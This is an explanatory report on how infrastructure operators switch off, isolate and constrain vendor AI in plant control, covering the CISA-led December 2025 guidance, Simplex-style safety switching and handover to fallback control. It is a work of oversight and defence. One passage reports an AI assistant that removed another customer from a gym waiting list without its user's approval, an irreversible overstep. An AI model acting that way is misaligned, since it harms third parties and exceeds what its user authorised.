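# Operator controls over AI in critical infrastructure: switching it off, running it offline and keeping plant data out of vendor training

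## What are operator controls over AI, and why are they sought?

Operator controls over AI are the technical and contractual means that an infrastructure operator, such as a water company or a railway, uses to govern the AI in the equipment and software it buys. Three of them concern AI from an outside supplier: the ability to switch AI functions off, the ability to run them without a connection to the supplier, and a say in whether plant data trains the supplier's models. All three appear in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published on 3 December 2025.

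### A water works and its suppliers

At a typical water works, pumps draw water from a river, dosing equipment adds chemicals that make the dirt clump together, filters remove the clumps, and a last dose of chlorine kills remaining germs before the water enters the mains. Sensors measure flow, pressure, cloudiness and chlorine along the way. Small computers read the sensors and adjust the pumps and valves, mostly automatically. These computers and devices are the works' operational technology (OT). CISA uses the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of OT, which covers any programmable system or device that interacts with the physical environment or manages devices that do, including fire control and door access systems. Mistakes in OT have physical consequences, so a wrong chlorine dose can't be left over a weekend as an error in an office spreadsheet often can.

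The operator is the organisation that owns or runs the works, and control-room staff are the people at its screens. A vendor supplies the equipment, the AI in it, or both. Often a contractor called an integrator joins products from several vendors into one working system and programs it for the site. A single AI function, a part of a product whose output comes from a trained model, can therefore involve several firms. The agencies advise operators to agree on responsibilities with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier, the integrator and the managed service provider. Otherwise, when an operator wants a function turned off, the firm it pays may be unable to do it because the model belongs to another firm further up the supply chain.

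### Where the AI sits

Engineers commonly describe the layout of such a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels, from the equipment that touches the process (level 0) to the company's business networks (levels 4 and 5). The agencies use it to map where AI turns up. Their examples, beside the matching parts of a water works, are these:

| Level | Equipment | At a water works | What AI does there |
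|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine probe, dosing pump, valve | Little; the devices produce data for models elsewhere |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | The small computer that sets the chlorine dose | Small pre-trained models spot anomalies, balance loads or help hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Supervisory control systems and their screens | The control-room display for one treatment line | Models detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
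| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past readings), production management systems | Years of pump vibration records | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary company IT | Planning, budgets, reporting | Language models and AI agents improve workflows; other tools analyse exported plant data |

Most AI at levels 0 to 3 consists of predictive models, which learn from past readings to forecast or classify new ones. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the operator has exported from the plant. There is good reason to keep them there, because their answers are sometimes plausible but false, and the same question can produce different answers because developers usually build in some randomness. The agencies conclude that operators should almost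 certainly not use language models for safety decisions in OT. Timing is a problem for any kind of AI that takes part in control, because it has to produce its output within the time the process allows.

The level also affects how hard each control is to obtain. A small pre-trained model inside a controller only performs inference, applying fixed parameters to new readings, which requires no connection to the vendor. A language model on the business network may well run on a cloud company's computers, and every query then sends some plant data off the site.

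Much plant automation relies on older techniques that are not AI in this sense. Engineers program controllers in ladder logic, with fixed rules such as "if the tank is full, stop the pump", and they have long used regression for forecasts. The agencies aim their guidance at machine learning, language models and AI agents (software that uses such models to act on its own), but say operators may also apply it to the older techniques.

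### AI that advises, AI that acts, and AI that comes built in

How much authority an AI function has matters as much as where it sits. Some functions only advise. CISA and its co-authors describe a hypothetical model that warns of failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The risk they list is that the operator replaces equipment too early. That wastes money slowly, and an engineer can inspect the generator before ordering parts. The agencies suggest that staff put such recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes.

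In other functions, the model's output opens a valve, shifts a setpoint or alters control logic. The agencies urge caution here because a problem can escalate before staff notice it, and they advise operators to limit active control by AI that has no human in the loop. The industry may be heading the other way. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, describes plants and grids moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and some companies exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. He gives no counts, and he runs Dragos, a company that sells OT security monitoring, which is among the remedies he recommends. Cisco, which sells network equipment and contributed to the agencies' guidance, also encourages the shift. In its *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), it tells utilities that scaling AI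 requires a move from human-in-the-loop workflows to decisions between machines.

A model that only advises staff can still affect how equipment is run. Staff who have relied on it for years may miss a hazard that it misses, and may lose the skill to run the equipment without it. The agencies list both as risks of dependency.

Operators also acquire AI unintentionally, because some OT devices now come with it built in. The agencies give the example of embedded models that predict changes in a power grid's frequency. Built-in AI can advise or act like any other AI, and it may need an internet connection to function. The agencies advise operators to consider, before they adopt AI, whether an established technology would do the job, but an operator that is simply replacing a worn-out relay has no reason to ask. It may not have listed the AI function in any inventory either. An operator that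 chooses an AI product can check which ones run offline, while one that receives AI as part of another device is limited to the controls the vendor offers.

### The worry behind each control

An off switch lets operators stop a model that produces unsafe output. Models drift, losing accuracy when the process changes or when readings differ from those in the training data. For example, a water treatment works that switches to another river in a drought may give its dosing model readings unlike any in its records. Staff often cannot trace why a model produced a given output, which slows diagnosis, and false alarms distract them or stop the plant unnecessarily. In each case, they need to take the model out of service and continue with fallback control, which is conventional automation or manual operation.

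Operators want to run AI offline so that they don't depend on a remote connection or on the vendor that provides the service. A remote link can give an attacker a way in, adds delay and can fail. The vendor can fail too. Lee expects an AI market correction at some point, and he urges operators to ask what would happen if an AI application or its data became unavailable overnight. Operators already depend heavily on vendors, even without AI. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation, surveyed 696 practitioners in 2026 about industrial control systems. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 10% said they could operate indefinitely if their primary automation vendor disappeared, and 58% said they would be down within a year. The question covered automation vendors in general, so the results don't measure reliance on AI itself.

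Operators care about training because it could expose sensitive data. Training adjusts a model's parameters using data, and traces of that data may persist in the model long after plant readings have lost their everyday use. Plant data also includes network diagrams and control logic, which stay useful to an attacker for years. Lee reports that several groups, some with state backing, have been taking configuration files and alarm data from industrial sites to learn how the physical processes work. One of them, which Dragos calls KAMACITE, spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure. CISA and its co-authors warn that gathering operational data in one place creates a risk, since an attacker who obtains it can plan a more precise attack. A vendor that pools data from many customers creates this risk. The agencies are also concerned about the loss of intellectual property and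 the power of foreign governments over vendors based in their territory.

An operator can have one of these controls without the others. A product may keep sending telemetry (usage and performance data) to its vendor after the operator disables an AI function. A vendor's promise never to train on plant data does not help a plant whose AI stops working when its network connection fails.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

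CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the guidance in collaboration with the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and the national cybersecurity authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The 25-page document sets out four principles for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

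The first principle, to understand AI, covers its risks, secure development and staff education. The second, on whether and how to use AI in OT, covers the business case, data security, the role of vendors and the difficulty of fitting AI to old equipment. Under the third, on governance and assurance, operators should assign responsibilities, test AI on non-production systems before it goes live, and check which technical standards apply, though the agencies observe that current international standards mostly fit AI in ordinary IT. Under the fourth, on oversight and failure, operators should keep an inventory of AI components and whatever relies on them, log inputs and outputs, and include in their incident plans how staff would bypass or replace an AI system.

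In section 2.3, the agencies advise operators to demand transparency and attention to security from vendors. Three of the section's six items are about knowing what is in the product. Operators should negotiate contracts that oblige vendors to detail the AI features, request a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components) and information on where the models run, and expect notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The other three items are the operator controls, and the agencies word some of them much more strongly than others.

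The agencies say operators should "specify conditions under which certain AI features can be disabled or enabled", and that control should lie with the operator. This instruction is clear but has gaps. "Certain" allows for features that nobody at the plant can turn off, and the agencies don't suggest any conditions. It is also unclear who "the operator" is, because the guidance uses the word for both the organisation and the person at the controls. If only head office can change a setting, the organisation may be satisfied even though the night shift can't use it.

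On connections, operators need only "ask if vendors can operate on premises or without continuous access" to the internet or the vendor's cloud. An operator who asks has followed the advice, even if the vendor answers no. The question is also loose, because an on-premises system runs on hardware at the operator's site but may still depend on outside connections, and a product that has to contact its vendor once a week does not need continuous access. A vendor could answer yes for either product, yet it could fail in an air-gapped plant, which has no network connection to outside systems.

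The agencies say that operators "may not want vendors to train AI on operational data" because it could be sensitive or include intellectual property, but they give no instruction on training. They recommend a data usage policy that clearly addresses data residency, communications paths, encryption and storage. That list omits training, so an operator's policy could cover all four elements and still leave the vendor free to train on everything it receives.

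Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies give more support to an off switch. They want failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation, and performance thresholds below which a plant goes back to its non-AI systems. They also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant. This keeps intruders out, but a plant that loses its link still loses any AI hosted off-site. Section 2.2 is firmer about data than the passage on vendors. It advises operators to keep training data within their control and to withhold sensitive data from AI models, especially those hosted by outside parties. Yet section 4.1 recommends that operators continuously refine their models with new OT data to improve precision. An operator whose vendor maintains the model will find it hard to do both unless the retraining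 takes place on the operator's own premises.

The agencies do not explain why the wording weakens from one control to the next. One guess is that it reflects the burden on vendors, since a switch takes modest engineering while an offline version or the loss of training data can affect the whole business. The US announcement has a similar emphasis. NSA (2025) picked out six key mitigations, including failsafe mechanisms and pushing data to a separate AI system, but did not mention vendors' use of data for training.

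The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and that following it is voluntary, so an operator can cite it in a negotiation, but a vendor can refuse what it asks for. They acknowledge contributions from BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations. Apart from BP, the named companies all sell network or security products, often with AI in them, and stand to gain if operators buy more protection for AI in OT. The acknowledgements do not show who influenced which passage. The list includes no large maker of industrial control systems, although those companies would have to build the off switches.

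### How common such AI is

Estimates of how much AI is used in OT vary widely, mainly because the surveys count different things. The highest come from Cisco, which surveyed more than 175 decision-makers at utilities in 19 countries about AI in their industrial operations. Mature deployment was reported by 17%, broad deployment across several sites by 45%, early deployment in selected areas by 23%, and exploration or pilots by 15%. These add up to 100%, so either every utility in the sample was at least exploring AI or the survey left out those that were not. All the firms had annual revenues above $100 million. Half of the respondents worked in renewable energy or the energy transition, and 3%, or about five people, worked in water. IT departments supplied 40% of respondents and OT departments 2%. The results are some evidence of how managers at large energy companies see their firms' use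 of AI, but very little evidence about water works.

Official European figures are lower, even though they count AI used anywhere in a company. According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, 34% of electricity and utilities companies in the EU used at least one AI technology in 2025, compared with 20% of all companies. In transport and storage, the share was generally below 12%. These figures would count a utility that only uses a chatbot to draft letters, so the share with AI in OT must be smaller, by an unknown amount.

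Water appears to lag well behind energy. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a trade survey of 100 professionals, describes AI adoption in asset management as almost nonexistent. An older academic study, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, has the soundest sampling of these sources, with a simple random sample of 49 large US water utilities. Twelve of them (24%) had used some form of AI, but only in experiments or partial models. Most of the others planned to use it within five years or thought they might.

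Surveys cover the use of AI for OT security monitoring separately. Muncaster's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that 33% of respondents to the SANS survey were deploying AI or automation tools to make up for possible staff shortages, most commonly to detect threats and anomalies. That figure combines AI with ordinary automation. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) presents a survey that the company co-sponsored and the analyst firm Takepoint Research conducted. It found that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one function, and 5.0% had AI agents in production. The announcement gives no sample size. Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026) was an online form,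 so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to fill it in.

In the same survey, only 11.9% of respondents had drawn up and checked a formal list of the AI decisions that could disrupt operations or directly affect equipment or safety systems. Without such a list, an operator with an off switch does not know which functions it most needs to be able to turn off.

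## What does it take to switch an AI function off safely?

Once an operator has listed its AI functions, it has to decide what "off" means for each one. A vendor can truthfully use the word for anything from hiding a screen panel to deleting a model, and any of these steps can leave something running.

### What "off" can mean

| Action | What stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the output | Staff no longer see the recommendation or alarm | The model, its data feed and any software that reads its output directly |
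| Remove authority to act | The plant's controllers ignore the model's commands | The model, which goes on calculating commands, and in some designs its training |
| Stop inference | The model produces nothing new | Data collection, telemetry and the last value the model wrote to a controller |
| Cut the connection | Data and commands no longer cross the link | A model on the operator's own hardware, or the last command from a remote one |
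| Remove the model | Inference cannot restart until someone reinstalls it | Data feeds, user accounts and network permissions, plus copies in backups and at the vendor |

When staff suspect a fault, the best first move is often to remove the AI's authority over the plant but leave it running. Engineers can then compare its commands with what the plant needs, at no risk to the plant. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial on the cooling plants of a university campus and a large mixed-use building. An AI from DeepMind and Google sent new settings to each plant every five minutes, but the building management system, from Trane Technologies, ignored them until someone flipped a switch to enable AI control. The system could return to its usual rule-based program at any time.

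An AI can keep learning when it is no longer in control. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested a neural network that controls voltage in a small local power grid. Whenever the conventional controller took over, their design trained the network further. Switching off an AI function may therefore not stop its training, so the operating procedure for each function should name the exact switch-off action and list what it leaves running.

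### Why advice is easier to switch off than control

An advisory function is simple to switch off because the plant does not need its output minute to minute. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate give the example of a model that predicts maintenance needs and has read-only access to plant data. If staff stop it, the equipment runs as before and the maintenance team goes back to its old inspection schedule.

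A model that sets control values is harder to switch off. Valves and pumps still need settings when the model's commands stop, so something else has to supply them. The replacement also takes over the plant in whatever condition the model left it. In the cooling trial, the AI chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of chillers, cooling towers and pumps in use. A rule-based program that takes over inherits a combination its own rules might never have produced. Luo and colleagues discarded two hours of data after every handover to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. They chose two hours as a precaution and did not measure how long the plant took to settle, but they evidently expected settling to take much longer than the switch itself.

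An AI is also harder to switch off safely if it controls equipment directly. The cooling AI recommended setpoints (target values), and conventional controllers adjusted the equipment to meet them. When the AI lost its authority, those controllers were already running and needed only new targets. If an AI moves a valve directly, nothing controls the valve when the AI stops. An operator that expects to need to switch the AI off therefore has good reason to prefer one that adjusts setpoints.

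### A handover, step by step

The plant first has to detect that something is wrong without relying on the AI's own status report. In the cooling trial, control reverted automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount. It also reverted if the AI produced no action, which could happen because of a bug or contradictory constraints. The controller needs a separate timer so that it treats the AI as failed if no new command arrives within a set period.

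Next, the plant's own controller withdraws the AI's authority by refusing its commands. Telling the AI to stop is less reliable, because the instruction may not get through a broken link and a faulty program may not act on it. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cloud-based AI that controlled cooling in Google's data centres. An on-site system checked each command against local limits before carrying it out. A checkpoint like that is a natural place for the switch. The checkpoint should also discard any queued commands, or an old one could take effect after the handover.

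When an AI function is switched off, the equipment it was controlling still needs a setting for a short time. The controller can hold the last value or ramp gradually towards a preset safe one. Holding works if the plant is stable at that value, as when a pump feeds a main with steady demand, but fails if the plant is moving towards a limit, as when a tank is filling. Ramping avoids that problem, but engineers must work out the safe value in advance, and it may differ between a dry summer and a wet winter.

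Fallback control then starts, and a person or an automated system has to confirm the state of the plant from measured flow, level and valve position, preferably using sensors that the AI did not use. The position of the switch is poor evidence because it only shows what staff asked for. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate suggest that staff learn to check AI output against alternatives such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings or their own senses. Staff can use the same checks to confirm the state of the plant after switching the AI off.

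Finally, the system logs when the event happened, what triggered it, which person or program acted, and the model's version and last inputs and outputs. The agencies advise operators to give the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from ordinary machine and user accounts. Without it, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a value came from the model or a person.

### Bumpless transfer

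Engineers call a handover "bumpless" if the equipment does not jump when control passes from one controller to another. The problem arises because many conventional controllers have a memory. A common type, the proportional-integral controller, calculates its output as

u = K × e + I

Here e is the gap between the target and the measurement, K is a fixed multiplier, and I is a running total that grows while the gap persists. If this controller is in standby while an AI moves the valve, the running total keeps growing in response to a gap the controller cannot close. At handover, the controller's output may be far from the valve's actual position.

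If the AI has left a valve 60% open and the standby controller's formula gives 35%, a direct switch would abruptly close the valve by 25 percentage points, which can send a damaging pressure surge down a water main. In a bumpless transfer, the controller resets its memory, the integral term I, at the moment of the switch so that the formula gives the valve's current position. If the proportional term K × e is 10%, the controller sets I to 50%. The output then starts at 60% and changes as the measurements require.

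A bumpless transfer is the right method when the AI's last value was reasonable. If the AI opened a valve too far, a bumpless transfer initially leaves it there and corrects it slowly. Operators therefore need a smooth handover for planned changes and an abrupt one for emergencies. Gamble and Gao list both a smooth transfer and an automatic return to a neutral state among their eight safety mechanisms.

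A designer could also avoid the jump by blending the two controllers, giving the safe one more weight as the plant nears a limit. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, chose a hard switch for a mobile robot instead, because blended control is hard to prove safe. Two controllers that are each sensible alone may issue commands that cancel out, as when one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right.

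### When staff can act and when the switch must be automatic

Whether a person can carry out the handover depends on how fast the plant approaches its limit. In an illustrative case, an AI function controlling the inflow to a tank goes wrong when the water is 1.0 m below the overflow level. Staff need a total of 10 minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and transfer control.

If the level rises by 0.05 m per minute, the tank overflows after 1.0 ÷ 0.05 = 20 minutes, so staff can finish the 10-minute job with 10 minutes to spare. At 0.2 m per minute, it overflows after 5 minutes, when they are halfway through, so the switch must be automatic. The break-even rate is 0.1 m per minute, but a prudent operator would automate well below it, because a job that takes 10 minutes on a weekday morning may take 25 at night with one person on shift.

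The rate to use is the fastest the equipment allows, since a faulty model may exceed the usual one. If the inflow valve, when fully open, can raise the tank's level by 0.2 m per minute, the tank needs an automatic switch, even if the level has never risen faster than 0.05 m per minute. The operator could instead fit a smaller valve or limit how far the AI can open the existing one. Google's engineers similarly confined their cooling AI to a narrower operating range, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some of the possible energy savings.

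### Safety instrumented systems

Hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system below both the AI and the fallback control. This is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or breakers whose only job is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit. On the tank, it might be a float switch wired to a valve that shuts off the inflow.

The safety system is valuable because it is independent of the AI. If the float switch shares a level sensor with the AI, one faulty reading can make both fail. The AI should not be able to change the safety system's settings, and turning the AI off should not affect the safety system. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate mention these systems only briefly, as an example of automation without machine learning, but they warn that attackers could manipulate AI to get around safety measures.

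A safety instrumented system usually protects people and equipment by stopping the process, which for a water company means interrupting supply. It therefore cannot replace a handover from AI to fallback control, which should begin well before the level at which the safety system trips.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a formal design for switching an AI function off automatically. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, such as a neural network, with a simple controller that engineers have verified and a decision module that chooses between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, not do the AI's job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft's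 automatic ground-collision avoidance system, whose backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Infrastructure needs a backup that also maintains service, because one that only shuts a water tank's inflow valve would prevent an overflow but eventually leave the town without water.

The decision module relies on the idea of a recoverable state, meaning one from which the simple controller can still keep the plant safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) notes that the set of recoverable states has to allow for physical inertia, because a plant does not respond instantly. Damare and colleagues define the switching condition as follows. Before carrying out the AI's proposed action, the module switches to the simple controller if the action could

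- lead to an unsafe state at any time during the next control period, or
- leave the plant in an unrecoverable state at the end of that period.

Suppose the level in the illustrative tank rises by at most 0.2 m per minute, the controller checks it once a minute and the inflow valve takes 2 minutes to close. If the level starts to need action just after a check, up to 3 minutes can pass before the valve is shut, and the level can rise 0.6 m. The module must therefore switch as soon as a check finds the level within 0.6 m of the limit. In a tank that normally has 1.0 m to spare, the level can rise almost 0.4 m under the AI's control before the module has to switch. In one that normally runs 0.5 m below the limit, the module would have to switch even at the normal level.

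For more complicated plants, calculating every state that an action could lead to takes too long. Damare and colleagues used a shortcut called a barrier certificate, a function h of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state. As long as h is above zero, the simple controller can keep the plant safe. The module estimates h one step ahead, subtracts the largest possible error in the estimate, and switches to the simple controller if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the plant is so close to its operating bounds that the error calculation might not hold.

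They tested the design on an industry-standard power simulator. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV, which put the upper limit at 0.4944 kV, and the module made a decision every 3.2 milliseconds. To provoke a switch, they replaced the AI with a dummy controller that kept pushing the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the module switched at an average of 0.4921 kV, about three steps (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have broken the limit. The researchers also searched 100,000 starting states in each of three grid layouts and found 8, 6 and 5 in which slightly altered inputs would make the neural network act unsafely. In all of these, the network broke the voltage limit when it ran alone but stayed within it under Simplex.

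Switching late lets the operator keep the benefit of the AI for longer. In one of the layouts tested, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the conventional controller. But a margin of 9 milliseconds is only as reliable as the plant model it is based on, and the simulated grid matched that model closely.

Jäger and colleagues tested a switch whose mathematical model matched the real machine less closely. Their robot had to stay within 1 m of a path while they injected steering faults. In an idealised simulation, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. On the physical robot, the same setting let it stray by between 5 and 11 m, depending on the configuration and the curve. Looking 10 steps ahead still allowed violations in one configuration. With 15 steps (0.75 seconds),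 the robot stayed within the limit throughout, and its largest deviation was 0.68 m. The decision took only 0.028 milliseconds on average, so the longer look-ahead was needed because of physics that the model had left out, such as wheel slip. Pumps, valves and long pipes have many such effects, so an operator that buys a product with a "proven" switch should ask to see the margin measured on its own equipment.

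The design requires a simple controller that engineers can verify, and many older plants don't have one. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof with checks while the system runs, so that even an unverified backup can be used. They proved that this version is also safe and demonstrated it on groups of robots and aircraft. It requires more computation during operation, and Jäger and colleagues warn that such checks can miss their deadlines on small embedded computers.

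The plant also needs a rule for handing control back to the AI, or it may flip between controllers every few seconds. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the simple controller to stay in charge for a minimum time so the system can settle. In the microgrid, control went back to the neural network within a few hundredths of a second. That suits voltage control, but operators at a water works have time to find out what went wrong before handing control back.

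### Performance thresholds

Simplex enforces only the limits it is configured to monitor. A chlorine-dosing model that drifts can waste chemicals for months without approaching a dangerous level. The agencies' performance thresholds for returning to non-AI systems can catch this slower failure, but the guidance contains no figures, so each operator has to choose its own.

It makes sense to judge the AI against what the fallback would have achieved in the same conditions. In the cooling trial, some constraints were so tight that both the AI and the rule-based program broke them, and the engineers had to revise them. If breaking a constraint like that triggered a handover, the plant would switch to a controller that also breaks it. The conditions should match because performance varies with them. Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers only at similar outdoor temperatures and levels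 of cooling demand, and a water works could do the same with the temperature and cloudiness of its river water.

For models that raise alarms, the agencies advise operators to weigh false alarms against how often real faults occur. If a pump fails once a year and the model raises a false alarm on 1% of days, staff will see three or four false alarms for every real failure. That may be acceptable if each check takes ten minutes, but not if each check requires stopping the pump.

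### Who holds the switch, and whether it stays off

In the cooling trial, DeepMind and Trane could each turn the AI off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, but only Trane could turn it back on. Making the AI easier to stop than to restart is sound, because an unnecessary stop usually reduces efficiency somewhat, while a premature restart can repeat the fault. Both firms were suppliers. Where the plant's operator holds the control instead, anyone on shift in the control room should be able to remove the AI's authority, but only a smaller group should be able to restore it, once they know the cause of the problem.

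The switch also has to work when other equipment fails. Staff can't use a button on the vendor's web page if the internet connection is down, or one on a control-room screen if the screen freezes. A physical selector wired to the local controller avoids both problems, and staff can see it from across the room.

A software update can turn an AI function back on after the operator has switched it off. The new software may restore default settings, rename the feature or move it into a module that the old setting does not cover. Restoring a controller from a backup made before the function was switched off can have the same effect. The guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate does not address this. The law firm Pillsbury, in its commentary on that guidance, recommends that contracts require timely notice of model changes, so the operator would at least know when to check. It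 is safer to block the AI's commands in a controller that the AI vendor's updates don't touch, and to check the setting after every update and restoration.

### Hidden dependencies

Other software may use an AI function's output without anyone having planned it. An engineer who finds a model's estimate of tomorrow's water demand useful may feed it into the pump schedule, and the energy-buying team may then rely on that schedule. If staff turn the model off, its last estimate may stay in the database and look normal, so the pumps follow an old forecast for days before anyone notices. The inventory that the agencies recommend should include such uses. Marking old values as invalid is a useful addition because it makes the error visible.

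Some dependencies on the AI are physical and would not appear in any inventory. At one site in the cooling trial, the temperature sensors inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the water supply. When the supply water was allowed to reach 45°F, the AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get that temperature. With the AI off, a conventional setpoint of 45°F would produce water at 43°F, which wastes energy but harms nobody. However, an AI could also compensate for a faulty chlorine probe without operators noticing, and switching it off would then leave the fallback control to dose on the wrong reading. Engineers should look for such corrections and recalibrate the sensors before they rely on the fallback.

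### Agents and actions that nobody can undo

Stopping an AI agent does not reverse what it has already done. The fullest official advice on this is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA, a co-author, announced it on 30 April (NSA, 2026).

The agencies ask organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. Before deployment, organisations should classify an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve any high-impact action, especially if it is difficult to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Staff should be able to watch and interrupt an agent while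 it works, audit and reverse its actions afterwards, and roll it back to a version known to behave well if it becomes unpredictable. The agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and to be unable to change their own permissions.

This advice is mainly for agents based on language models in ordinary IT, and it refers readers to the December 2025 guidance for OT. Two parts of it need adapting for a plant. Rolling back software doesn't remove an overdose of chlorine that has already entered the water mains. And "stop and ask" is a safe default for an agent that pays invoices, but a pump that stops to wait for an answer may cause an emergency, so the default in a plant has to be a handover to fallback control.

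Even in IT, AI agents have already taken actions that could not be undone. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant whose user had asked it to book gym classes. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not reverse the change. The stakes were trivial, but switching the assistant off afterwards would not have restored the customer's place. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude most control of infrastructure.

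### The cost of switching off a detector

Switching off AI that detects faults or intrusions carries a different risk, because the plant runs as before and the alarm list is empty. Staff who rely on the detector may assume that nothing is wrong. The display should therefore show clearly that detection is off, and the operator should choose a substitute in advance, such as fixed alarm limits, extra inspection rounds or conventional rules for suspicious network traffic.

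The harm from a gap in monitoring depends on how quickly the problem develops. A model that warns of generator failure 30 days ahead can be off for a week and still leave at least 23 days' notice of most faults, provided that the sensors keep recording and the model works through the backlog when it returns. A week without intrusion detection can be much more serious, because an intruder may need only hours. An intruder would also want detection switched off, so the operator has reason to require a second person's approval before anyone turns off a security function. That rule would be wrong for a dosing controller.

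If a security product both detects attacks and responds to them, staff can switch off the response and keep the detection, but only if the vendor has built separate switches for the two. For example, if an agent starts to block legitimate traffic between a control room and its pumps, staff can remove its authority to block while it continues to raise alarms. In guidance of 24 July 2026 on agents for cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to have ways to halt such agents and reverse their actions.

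### Testing the switch

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommend testing AI in stages, first on test infrastructure, then on non-production systems with real hardware attached, and last in the live plant. The same stages suit the off switch. The robot experiment is a good reason to complete all of them. Looking one step ahead kept the robot within its limit in every idealised run but not in a more realistic simulation. Looking 10 steps ahead worked in that simulation but still sometimes failed on the physical robot.

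A useful shutdown test injects a fault instead of only pressing the off button. Damare and colleagues substituted a controller that drove the voltage towards its limit, and Jäger and colleagues reversed the robot's steering in their simulations. At a water works, engineers could feed the model a frozen sensor reading, delay its commands, cut its connection or make it command maximum inflow, each time at both low and high demand. They would time every step of the handover and compare the total with the time available, as in the tank example. They would also check what is still running afterwards, whether other systems detect that the AI's output is missing, and whether the AI stays off after a restart and an update. Pillsbury says operators should also regularly test whether staff are ready to work without AI.

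Frequent use may be the best test of a fallback controller. To compare the AI fairly with a rule-based program, Luo and colleagues alternated between them daily for three months at each site, which made the handover routine and gave any weakness in the rule-based program many chances to appear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly describes the evidence as two field experiments and not a lasting rollout, and a cooling plant tolerates mistakes better than chlorine dosing does. Still, the AI used about 9% less energy than the rule-based program at one site and 13% less at the other, so a plant that ran on fallback control one day in ten would lose roughly a tenth of that saving, or about 1% of its cooling energy. The AI's advantage was smallest in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment was already running near its capacity, so a drill in those conditions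 would use less extra energy but leave less room for mistakes.

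## Can staff run the plant without the AI?

When staff switch off an AI function, conventional automation can hold a dosing pump at its target, but someone still has to choose the target. At a water works that has relied on a dosing model for several years, a person on shift must decide how much chemical to add from the cloudiness and temperature of the river water. If nobody has done this since the model arrived, staff will hesitate to switch the model off, and once it is off they may choose worse doses than the model they distrusted.

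CISA and its co-authors warn that reliance on AI erodes manual skills. They cite no study for this, but the reasoning behind it is more than forty years old.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems of the people who run it. In Bainbridge's account, designers see staff as unreliable and automate as much as possible. Staff must then do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, watch the automation, and take over when it fails. These are the hardest parts of the job, and staff no longer keep in practice by doing the easier parts.

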